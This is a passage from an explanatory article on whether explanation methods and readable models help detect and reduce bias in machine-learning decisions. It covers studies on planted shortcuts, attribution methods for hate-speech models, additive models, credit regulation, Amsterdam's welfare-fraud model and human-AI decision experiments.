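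Counterfactuals can provide evidence that a model is biased, but not that it is unbiased. The paper's example is a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which shows that race affected the network's predictions for them. Those for white students did not change race, but this is no evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of the changes that would alter the output.

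In the postcode example, the nearest counterfactual changes the postcode and does not refer to the group. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends counterfactual explanations, but concludes that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

### Planting a shortcut to see whether anyone finds it

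Testing an explanation method on an ordinary model is difficult because nobody knows for certain what the model relies on. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by adding a shortcut to the training data themselves. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then trained a network on the modified dataset.

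To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the planted class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did, whichever signal was added. They then tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions highlighted the pixels that most affected the output. Concept activation measured how strongly the output responded to a user-defined concept, such as "tag". The third kind ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

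For attributions, the researchers scored the similarity of two highlighted images from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Guided backpropagation is one of the four attribution methods. These are the results for tags on hand X-rays.

| Measure | What it compares | Guided backpropagation | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
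| Known signal (high is good) | The faulty network's explanation of a tagged image, and an ideal one that highlights only the tag | 0.81 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Cause for concern (low is good) | The faulty and sound networks' explanations of an untagged image | 0.75 | 0.35–0.39 |
| False alarm (low is good) | The faulty and sound networks' explanations of a tagged image | 0.68 | 0.51–0.55 |

All four methods found the tag when the image contained one, so they work reasonably well for someone who already suspects the tag. The method that was best at finding it did worst on the other two measures. False alarms were a general problem, because attributions often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it.

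The low values for cause for concern mean that the two networks' explanations of ordinary images differed. This is less encouraging than it looks, because an engineer usually has only one network and no sound one to compare it with. No attribution method reliably detected the signal when it was a blurred background. Concept activation found tags and stripes with fewer false alarms, but only if someone thought to test for them, and it also struggled with blur.

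Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned a random half of the participants about possible false signals. The table gives the median rating of the faulty model.

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
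| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the model. Showing people the influential training images also lowered the sound model's median to 3, so part of the effect may have been general doubt.

An earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. So people can notice a cue that nobody has warned them about. But snow fills much of a photograph, the students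 knew what a shortcut was, and nearly half of them had already thought of snow.

The two experiments suggest that explanations help most when a shortcut is visible and someone has a reason to suspect it. A chest drain is visible, but the type of scanner, which Adebayo and colleagues mention as a shortcut in a network that detected hip fractures, may not be. In a table of loan applicants, a postcode column is as visible as a tag. A pattern spread across rent, address history and type of job is probably more like the blur.

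### Finding biased predictions in hate-speech detection

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for models that label online comments as toxic or not. Such models can base a label on the mention of a group instead of on what the commenter says about it. The researchers measured this by replacing the words for one group with words for another, for example "black" with "white", and recording how much the probability of the predicted label changed. They then checked whether 16 variants of feature attribution gave the group words higher scores in the comments where that probability changed most.

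The table gives the average size of the correlation for comments about race. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, for this task. They simply asked Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, for its verdict.

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the direction of the effect | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, combined by overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
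| Gradient, combined by averaging | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best methods helped identify biased predictions, and also worked on other models and a second collection of comments. But the highest figures are partly due to the similarity between occlusion, which removes a word, and the bias measure, which replaces it. Both record how far the output moves. On Qwen3-4B, even the best correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

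The researchers next tried to use attributions to choose the fairest of several models. They ranked seven versions of BERT and four ways of prompting Qwen3-4B by how heavily each appeared to rely on group words in a sample of up to 500 comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping the group words in the same sample and measuring the change directly. Direct measurement put the prompted models in exactly the right order, and it often took less computation than attribution.

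One reason may be that training a model to be less biased also changes how its attributions behave, so scores from different models aren't comparable. However, neither the direct test nor the attributions predicted gaps in error rates between groups better than chance.

The third use was in training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on group words, so that the model minimised

total loss = ordinary loss + α × average attribution to group words

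with α setting the strength of the penalty. In one experiment they reduced race bias in BERT using integrated gradients, a method that adds up an input's effect along a path from a blank input to the real one. They tuned α separately for each measure of bias. The gaps are in percentage points and compare comments that mention Black people with those that mention white people.

| Measure | Before | After |
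|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 |
| Average change when group words are swapped | 3.64 | 2.98 |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 |

The gap in false negatives, which here are toxic comments that the model misses, shrank by three quarters, while overall accuracy fell by about one point. But the gaps in accuracy and in false positives at least doubled, even in the versions tuned to reduce them. The gap in false negatives also fell most consistently across the study's other methods, models and types of bias. Wang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that attributions can help to reduce a bias. However, their method needed a list of group words, and direct measurements of bias to set α and check the result.

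### When methods disagree

The correlations for BERT range from 0.06 to 0.66, although every method explained the same predictions. Some of the disagreement comes from details that a user would never see. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the gradient method scores every number in the list. Combining these scores by their overall size gave a correlation of 0.50, while averaging them, which lets positive and negative scores cancel out, gave 0.06.

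Choosing the method that describes the model most accurately doesn't necessarily settle such disagreements, because another method may be better at revealing bias. One test of accuracy deletes the words that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. On BERT, a method called DecompX had the largest fall, at 16.08, but its correlation with bias was only 0.40. Occlusion without direction had a fall of just 0.79 and the highest correlation, 0.66. This can happen because a method that ignores direction also gives a high rank to words that push strongly against the prediction. Deleting those words doesn't reduce the model's confidence, but they may still be the ones that reveal the bias.

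Readability was no better a guide. In a small trial with 48 comments, annotators used explanations to rate how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. They found one gradient-based method the easiest to interpret, but their ratings with it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the measured bias. With occlusion, ignoring direction, the correlation was 0.43. A company that can choose among methods can pick the one whose results suit it best. People can also make an unfair model's explanations look fair.

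### Some groups may get worse explanations

An explanation method can be accurate on average and still be inaccurate for one group. In the lending example, the chance of repayment rises by 4 points per £1,000 up to an income of £20,000 and then stops rising. For an applicant on £15,000, a line fitted to incomes of £10,000, £15,000 and £20,000 has a slope of 4, which is correct. For an applicant on £20,000, a line fitted to £15,000, £20,000 and £25,000 has a slope of 2, which is wrong in both directions. Losing £1,000 would lower this applicant's chance by 4 points, and earning £1,000 more would not change it. If most salaried workers earn about £15,000 and most fruit growers about £20,000, the growers get worse explanations from the same method.

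*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that minority groups are particularly exposed to this. They often have few records in the training data, so a local approximation is based on less data and varies more from one run to the next. The argument is plausible, but the gap has to be measured for each model because its size will differ. The survey describes two measures. The first compares the average quality of explanations in each group, and the second compares the share of explanations that reach a minimum quality. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.9 for salaried workers and 0.7 for growers. The gap on the first measure is then 0.2. If 85% of the salaried workers' explanations and 40% of the growers' score at least 0.8, the gap on the second is 45 percentage points.

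The survey also proposes a stricter standard, under which people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive explanations that do not depend on their group. "Relevant" excludes both the protected characteristic and its proxies. For the model that uses only postcode, this standard detects what independent filling seemed to miss, because postcode scores +0.5 for everyone in one group and −0.5 for everyone in the other, even though group itself scores zero. However, someone must first recognise postcode as a proxy, which is usually what an auditor is trying to find out.

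Equally good explanations may not be equally useful. The survey recommends comparing how hard it would be for people in each group to act on the advice they receive. A bank might correctly tell both a clerk and a fruit grower that income in every month of the year would have secured the loan. The clerk could perhaps arrange that by avoiding a gap between jobs, but the grower would have to stop growing fruit.

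## Does requiring a simple, readable model reduce bias?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones, because post hoc explanations can be inaccurate. Rudin also favours interpretable models because she expects bias to be easier to detect and debate in a model people can read.

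### The case for readable models

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it works. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in US data. A second model that imitates one of these but uses race could make nearly the same predictions, but telling defendants that the original model predicts their arrest because they are Black would be false. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the court risk score, when it fitted its own model with race as an input and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. That criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's counts of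 errors in each group, which require no explanation of the model.

Complicated models also leave more room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information per defendant. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for tables with meaningful columns, and gives an example with three rules. Predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is

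- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can read them, see that they treat a 19-year-old man with no record as a likely reoffender but not a 19-year-old woman with no record, and object. However, the comparison covers all defendants together, so it doesn't show that the rules would narrow the gap between Black and white defendants. The conflict between fairness measures also remains, because it comes from different base rates, not from a model's complexity.

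Rudin argues that accurate, readable models often exist because many models are usually about equally accurate on a limited set of records. If this group of models, called the *Rashomon set*, is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one. This doesn't imply that the readable model will be the fairest.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This second proposal looks more useful now, because tabular foundation models have raised the accuracy of opaque models on many tables. Each organisation would have to measure whether the improvement is worth having for a particular decision.

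### How additive models work

A linear model is easy to read but can only fit straight lines. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) lets each column follow a curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve for one column of the data. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g(p) is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a bank's model starts at 1.0, adds 0.8 for an applicant's income, and subtracts 1.2 for a recent missed payment. The total is 0.6, which corresponds to a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁶), or about 65%. A reader can look up each contribution on a graph of that column's curve.

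The curve for income can rise steeply and then level off, which fixes the problem with the bank's straight line. But a plain additive model still can't learn that seasonal instalments suit fruit growers but not salaried workers, because that depends on the combination of two columns. A variant called GA²M adds terms for selected pairs of columns and displays them as heat maps.

An *explainable boosting machine* is an additive model that uses gradient boosting to build each curve from many small decision trees, each using only one column. Training goes through the columns in turn, which spreads the credit across columns that carry similar information.

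### The asthma rule

The best-known success of readable models comes from a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a less accurate, readable model had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The pattern in the earlier asthma example held only because patients with asthma usually received intensive care, so using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds, because they could correct the pattern by changing the weight on asthma.

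Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data on 14,199 of these patients in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Their GA²M had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may also get earlier or more aggressive treatment. An expert can delete the term that produces such a pattern or redraw its graph.

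Ordinary testing would have missed this problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk scored well. Whether that prediction is a mistake depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before it guides treatment.

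The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew it made no medical sense. But a loan officer wouldn't be surprised by a graph showing that people who recently moved house repay less often, even if the opposite were true of travelling workers. Repairing the graph changes the model, but Caruana and colleagues did not test whether it also led to better care.

### Equally accurate models with different stories

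A readable model has its own inductive bias, so its graphs partly reflect the method used to train it. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ways of training additive models on ten datasets. Four of the methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another. Yet on the Florida reoffending data, one additive model showed no effect of race, while another that was about as accurate showed a strong effect.

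This can happen when columns overlap. Suppose postcode and ethnic group always match in the bank's records. A model that subtracts 1 for a certain postcode makes the same predictions as one that subtracts 0.5 for the postcode and 0.5 for the group, but only the second model's graphs show a difference between groups. A standard explainable boosting machine tends to split the effect between overlapping columns. Chang and colleagues also built a "best-first" version, which adds each tree for whichever column reduces the error most. This version relied on fewer columns and showed little or no effect of race or sex.

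They then compared the two versions' prediction loss (lower is better). The census data show who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the percentages are calculated from unrounded losses.

| Data | Group | People | Standard version | Best-first version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| Reoffending | White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
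| Reoffending | Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| Reoffending | Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
| Census | Everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
| Census | White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% |
| Census | "Other" | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that additive models using few columns can be unfair to rare groups. The reoffending figures are weak evidence for this because 31 or 11 people are too few to infer much from. The census figures are better evidence, but the "Other" group had a lower loss than the population as a whole under both versions. The census figures therefore show that simplification can harm predictions more for small groups, but not that these groups end up with the worst predictions.

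The overall figure can easily hide such a loss. When the researchers removed race from the standard model of the census data, its loss rose by 0.15% overall but by 5.6% for the 311 people in the category "Indian/Eskimo".

A curve's shape also depends on the training method. In a set of intensive-care records, someone had filled in missing measurements of blood oxygen with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the risk of death appeared to drop sharply at exactly 332. The explainable boosting machine showed the drop, which would alert an analyst to the filled-in values. A method that fits smooth curves couldn't represent the drop, and underestimated the risk for patients with measurements near 332. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from smooth curves, the tree-based models showed sudden jumps that weren't in those curves.

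A bank therefore can't tell from one graph which features come from its applicants and which from its software. It could fit several kinds of additive model and investigate wherever the models disagree.

### When simplifying costs both accuracy and equity

Simplifying a model by removing information can harm a disadvantaged group even when the model doesn't use group membership. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) illustrates this with a college that stops reading admissions essays, so disadvantaged applicants who write well lose a chance to show it.

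Suppose 100 applicants from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D all have good grades. Of these, 80 in A and 40 in D wrote strong essays. In either group, applicants with strong essays have a 90% chance of graduating and the others have a 50% chance. The table shows what happens if the college has 100 places and picks at random among applicants it ranks equally.

| Ranking rule | Expected graduation rate | Share of places for D |
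|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 74% | 50% |
| Grades and group | 82% | 0% |
| Grades and essays | 90% | 33% |
| D's strong essays first, then everyone else equally | 78% | 62.5% |

The last rule is both more accurate and more equitable than using grades alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that for any simple rule, there is a more complex one that is at least as accurate and at least as equitable however many places there are, and strictly better on both measures for some number of places. To prove this, they separate some of the applicants whom the simple rule treats alike, for example by moving above-average members of D up the ranking or below-average members of A down it.

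Their second theorem proves that whenever a rule that ignores group treats applicants of different true value as the same, adding group membership improves accuracy and reduces D's share of places. A college that reads the essays gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, since a strong essay means a 90% chance of graduating in either group. Without the essays, group membership helps predict essay quality. Applicants in A have an average chance of 82% and those in D 66%, so a college interested only in graduation rates would fill every place from A.

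A field experiment by Agan and Starr, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, found a similar effect in hiring. After some US localities stopped employers from asking whether applicants had a criminal record, racial disparities in callbacks increased. One interpretation is that employers without this information relied more on race.

The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- Two applicants with the same features have the same true value, whatever their group.
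- The ratio of A's members to D's rises with true value.
- No two different sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence.
- For the first theorem, a simple rule sorts applicants by fixing some features and ignoring the others, and scores each resulting set by its average.

The definition of a simple rule covers small decision trees and models that drop columns, but not every readable model. An additive model that keeps all the columns doesn't group applicants in this way.

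A complex model is not necessarily fairer than a simple one. In the table, reading everyone's essays raises the graduation rate but cuts D's share of places from 50% to 33%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example shows the same pattern. Their theorem proves only that some better rule exists, and that rule may have to use group membership, which the law sometimes forbids. They also measure equity by the share of places, so a rule that is equitable by their measure could still have unequal error rates.

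### Regulating a lender without reading its whole model

A regulator that allowed complex models would need some way to control them. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare two policies for a regulator who can understand only a short formula. In their main case, the lender wants accurate predictions and the regulator also wants similar scores for minority and majority applicants:

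lender's loss = average of (y − f(x))²

regulator's loss = lender's loss + λ × (majority's average score − minority's average score)

Here y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise, f(x) is the lender's score, and λ is the weight the regulator puts on the gap.

Under a simple-model rule, the lender may use only a linear formula with a few variables, and the regulator can control that formula completely. Under an explanation-based rule, the lender may use any model, but the regulator fits a short linear formula to the model's scores and requires the formula's coefficients to have certain values. The lender does best by accepting those coefficients and keeping everything in its preferred model that the short formula doesn't capture.

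Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the two sides want different scores, the explanation-based rule is better for the regulator if and only if

error in summarising the disagreement < error in summarising the regulator's ideal model

The disagreement is the difference between the scores the lender wants and those the regulator wants. If a few variables capture it well, the regulator can correct it and leave the rest of a complex model alone. A simple model is better when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or when simplifying the model loses little accuracy.

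The choice of variables in the short formula can also affect bias. Suppose an employer's model adds 10 points for a degree and subtracts 10 for a gap in the applicant's work history. Men and women are equally likely to have degrees, but 50% of women and 10% of men have gaps. Women therefore score 4 points lower than men on average.

A *general explainer* picks the variable that accounts for the most variation in scores. The degree accounts for 25 units (10² × 0.5 × 0.5) and the work-history gap for 21 (10² × 0.3 × 0.7), so it picks the degree. Its summary would be accurate but would give the company no control over the difference between men and women. A *targeted explainer* picks the variable most closely related to the disagreement, which here is the work-history gap. If the company then limits the deduction for a gap to 2 points, the difference between men and women falls to 0.8 points.

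Blattner and colleagues tested the policies on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. The complex models were boosted trees. The simple models and the explainers each used five variables. The approval gap is the majority's approval rate minus the minority's when the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. The other gap is the difference in average scores, also in percentage points.

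| Model | Approval gap | Score gap | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restrictions | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general explainer | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |

According to the paper's introduction, a simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point. The detailed results show a larger, considerable reduction, to 1.79 points under the lender's simple model and 1.00 under the regulator's. The complex model with a targeted explainer nearly eliminated the gap and was also more accurate. However, the regulator's simple model had the smallest gap in average scores of the restricted models.

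Much of the simple models' inaccuracy came from discarding variables. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, almost as low as that of the boosted trees. This supports Rudin's claim that complicated models often add little, although few people could read a formula with 518 terms. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against limiting models to five variables than against readable models in general.

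The targeted explainer also needed information beyond a description of the model. Blattner and colleagues estimated each person's minority status from names and addresses, then chose the five variables that best predicted it. These included average credit limits, while the general explainer focused more on past missed payments. The regulator in the study also knew the relevant patterns in the data and could dictate coefficients to the lender, which is much more power than a right to an explanation. Everyone in the main dataset had already obtained a credit card, so the results may not hold for people lenders usually refuse.

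### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a readable model, an explainable boosting machine called Smart Check, on real welfare applicants. The model picked out applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so being picked by mistake was harmful. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model and the city's results.

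The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It did not use gender or nationality, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. Its labels came from 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn to repeat caseworkers' mistakes. The city admitted that the labelling involved subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice.

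The city tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators checked the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
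| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Dutch applicants did worse on the last measure.

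The city also tested its caseworkers, who showed the opposite tendency. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to about 50. The cases without that label get the opposite adjustment, so that nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. The city's version of this technique almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and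 so did the disadvantage to full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to protect.

The city then piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. Before the results were in, *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, however, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants did worse than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. In November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot.

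Nobody has established why the gaps reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low, which could explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Chance may also have contributed, since the 1,600 applications were split among several groups.

Comparing outcomes between groups revealed every one of these gaps. The model's 15 readable graphs did not cover nationality or gender, because neither was an input, and they could not show how often the model wrongly flagged women. Openness helped in other ways. The journalists could see how the model would score an imaginary applicant, and a council representing benefit recipients persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age, though the council could have objected to the list of inputs without a readable model.

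This single case can't show whether readability made the bias smaller or larger, because the city did not build an opaque model for comparison. Privacy law also prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and gave them only totals. The city could not exactly reproduce how it had earlier divided the data, or all of its published figures. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

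When the city stopped the pilot, the decisions went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. A data scientist who had worked on Smart Check pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

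## Do people who see explanations make fairer decisions?

Amsterdam ended up choosing between its model and its caseworkers. Many organisations instead combine the two in a system where software gives advice on each case and an employee can overrule it. Supporters of explanations hope that explaining the advice will help the employee spot bias in it.

Overruling more advice doesn't necessarily make decisions better. Suppose a bank's system gives the right advice about 90 of every 100 salaried workers but only 60 of every 100 fruit growers. If a loan officer overrules a share h of the wrong advice and a share f of the right advice, then

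change in correct decisions = h × wrong advice − f × right advice

| What the officer overrules | Correct, salaried workers | Correct, growers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| A fifth of all advice, right or wrong | 74% | 56% | 18 points |
| Half of the wrong advice and 5% of the right advice | 90.5% | 77% | 13.5 points |

The officer who overrules a fifth of all advice narrows the gap by 12 points but makes worse decisions for both groups. An explanation that only makes people more suspicious could have the same effect. To make decisions both fairer and more accurate, an explanation has to help people pick out the wrong advice and overrule it.

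### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

In a randomised trial in 13 US states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a systematically biased one in three others. About half of them also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

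| Advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model reduced accuracy nearly as much with explanations as without them. The difference was 2.3 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have made the loss slightly worse or prevented more than half of it. The main result was also about accuracy across all patients, not gaps between groups.

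An experiment at a Chinese teaching hospital shows more clearly how explanations can mislead. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students 15 real cases each, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. On those figures, the overall gain is

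0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 = 1.9 percentage points

(The paper gives 3.2, which is the first term alone.)

The students relied too much on explained advice whether or not it was right. They behaved as if it were about 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Those who had been least sure of their own diagnosis lost the most from wrong advice, 14.4 points.

This can widen a gap between groups even when every group benefits. If explanations had the same effects on the bank's loan officers, the accuracy of their decisions would rise by 3.4 points for salaried workers (0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6) but only 0.7 points for growers (0.6 × 4.3 − 0.4 × 4.6), because the system is wrong about growers more often. Explanations would lower accuracy for any group about which the system was right less than about 52% of the time.

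Newer systems make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but their explanations may also be more persuasive. Experience may not protect people either. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The research suggests that AI systems that explain themselves can lead to worse decisions than systems that only make a recommendation.

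### The same advice with different words highlighted

An explanation can also change people's decisions by making the same advice look fair or unfair. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They trained two models that gave identical recommendations, one relying on gendered words and the other on words relevant to the job. Both made mistakes that followed stereotypes, such as labelling female professors as teachers.

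Some participants saw only the recommendations. Others also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. When the highlighted words were gendered, participants thought the system less fair and overruled it more often, mainly by going against the stereotype. This narrowed the differences in error rates between men and women. When the highlighted words were job-related, participants made more decisions that matched the stereotype, and the differences widened.

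Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate or better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The gap between women's and men's error rates can still shrink, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model labels 20 of 50 women professors and 45 of 50 women teachers as teachers, and mislabels 10% of men professors. Participants reverse a fifth of the "teacher" labels in each group of women without knowing which are wrong, correcting the labels of 4 professors and mislabelling 9 teachers. The share of women professors who are mislabelled falls from 40% to 32%, closer to the men's 10%, but the total number of mistakes about women rises from 25 to 30.

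The result casts doubt on checking fairness by looking for sensitive words. The two models made identical recommendations, so the one whose explanations looked acceptable was as biased as the other. A company that removed gendered words from its model without changing the advice could make its staff less likely to challenge that advice.

### When people treat the same advice differently

People can also give advice more weight when it concerns one group than when it concerns another. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, measured this with a simple ratio:

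influence = (person's estimate − average unaided estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − average unaided estimate)

Suppose people without AI estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending at 40%, the model estimates 60%, and a participant who sees the model's score says 55%. The participant's estimate is 15 points above the 40% baseline, out of a 20-point gap, so the model's influence is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. If influence averaged 0.75 for Black defendants and 0.25 for white defendants, the same advice would raise risk estimates by 15 points for Black defendants and 5 for white defendants. The final decisions would then be unequal even if the model treated the two groups alike.

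Ibrahim and colleagues used the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute. Each of 559 online participants estimated the risk for 30 defendants. One group had no AI and another saw only the model's score. Two more groups saw SHAP explanations, one in full and the other reduced to the strongest factor in each direction. The last two saw counterfactual explanations, which could change any input for one group but only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge for the other.

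Different explanations helped people judge different things about the model, such as its accuracy or its fairness. But no explanation improved all three of the qualities measured in people's own predictions: accuracy, fairness and reliability, which means depending on the model as much as its accuracy warrants. The participants were not judges, so any effect could be larger or smaller in a real court.

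In a study of rental bids, explanations made decisions less fair. For *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin asked online participants to act as travel agents and bid for real New York City listings, with profiles that included the host's race. Participants earned half the difference between the client's budget and their bid, but only if the bid was at least the host's asking price.

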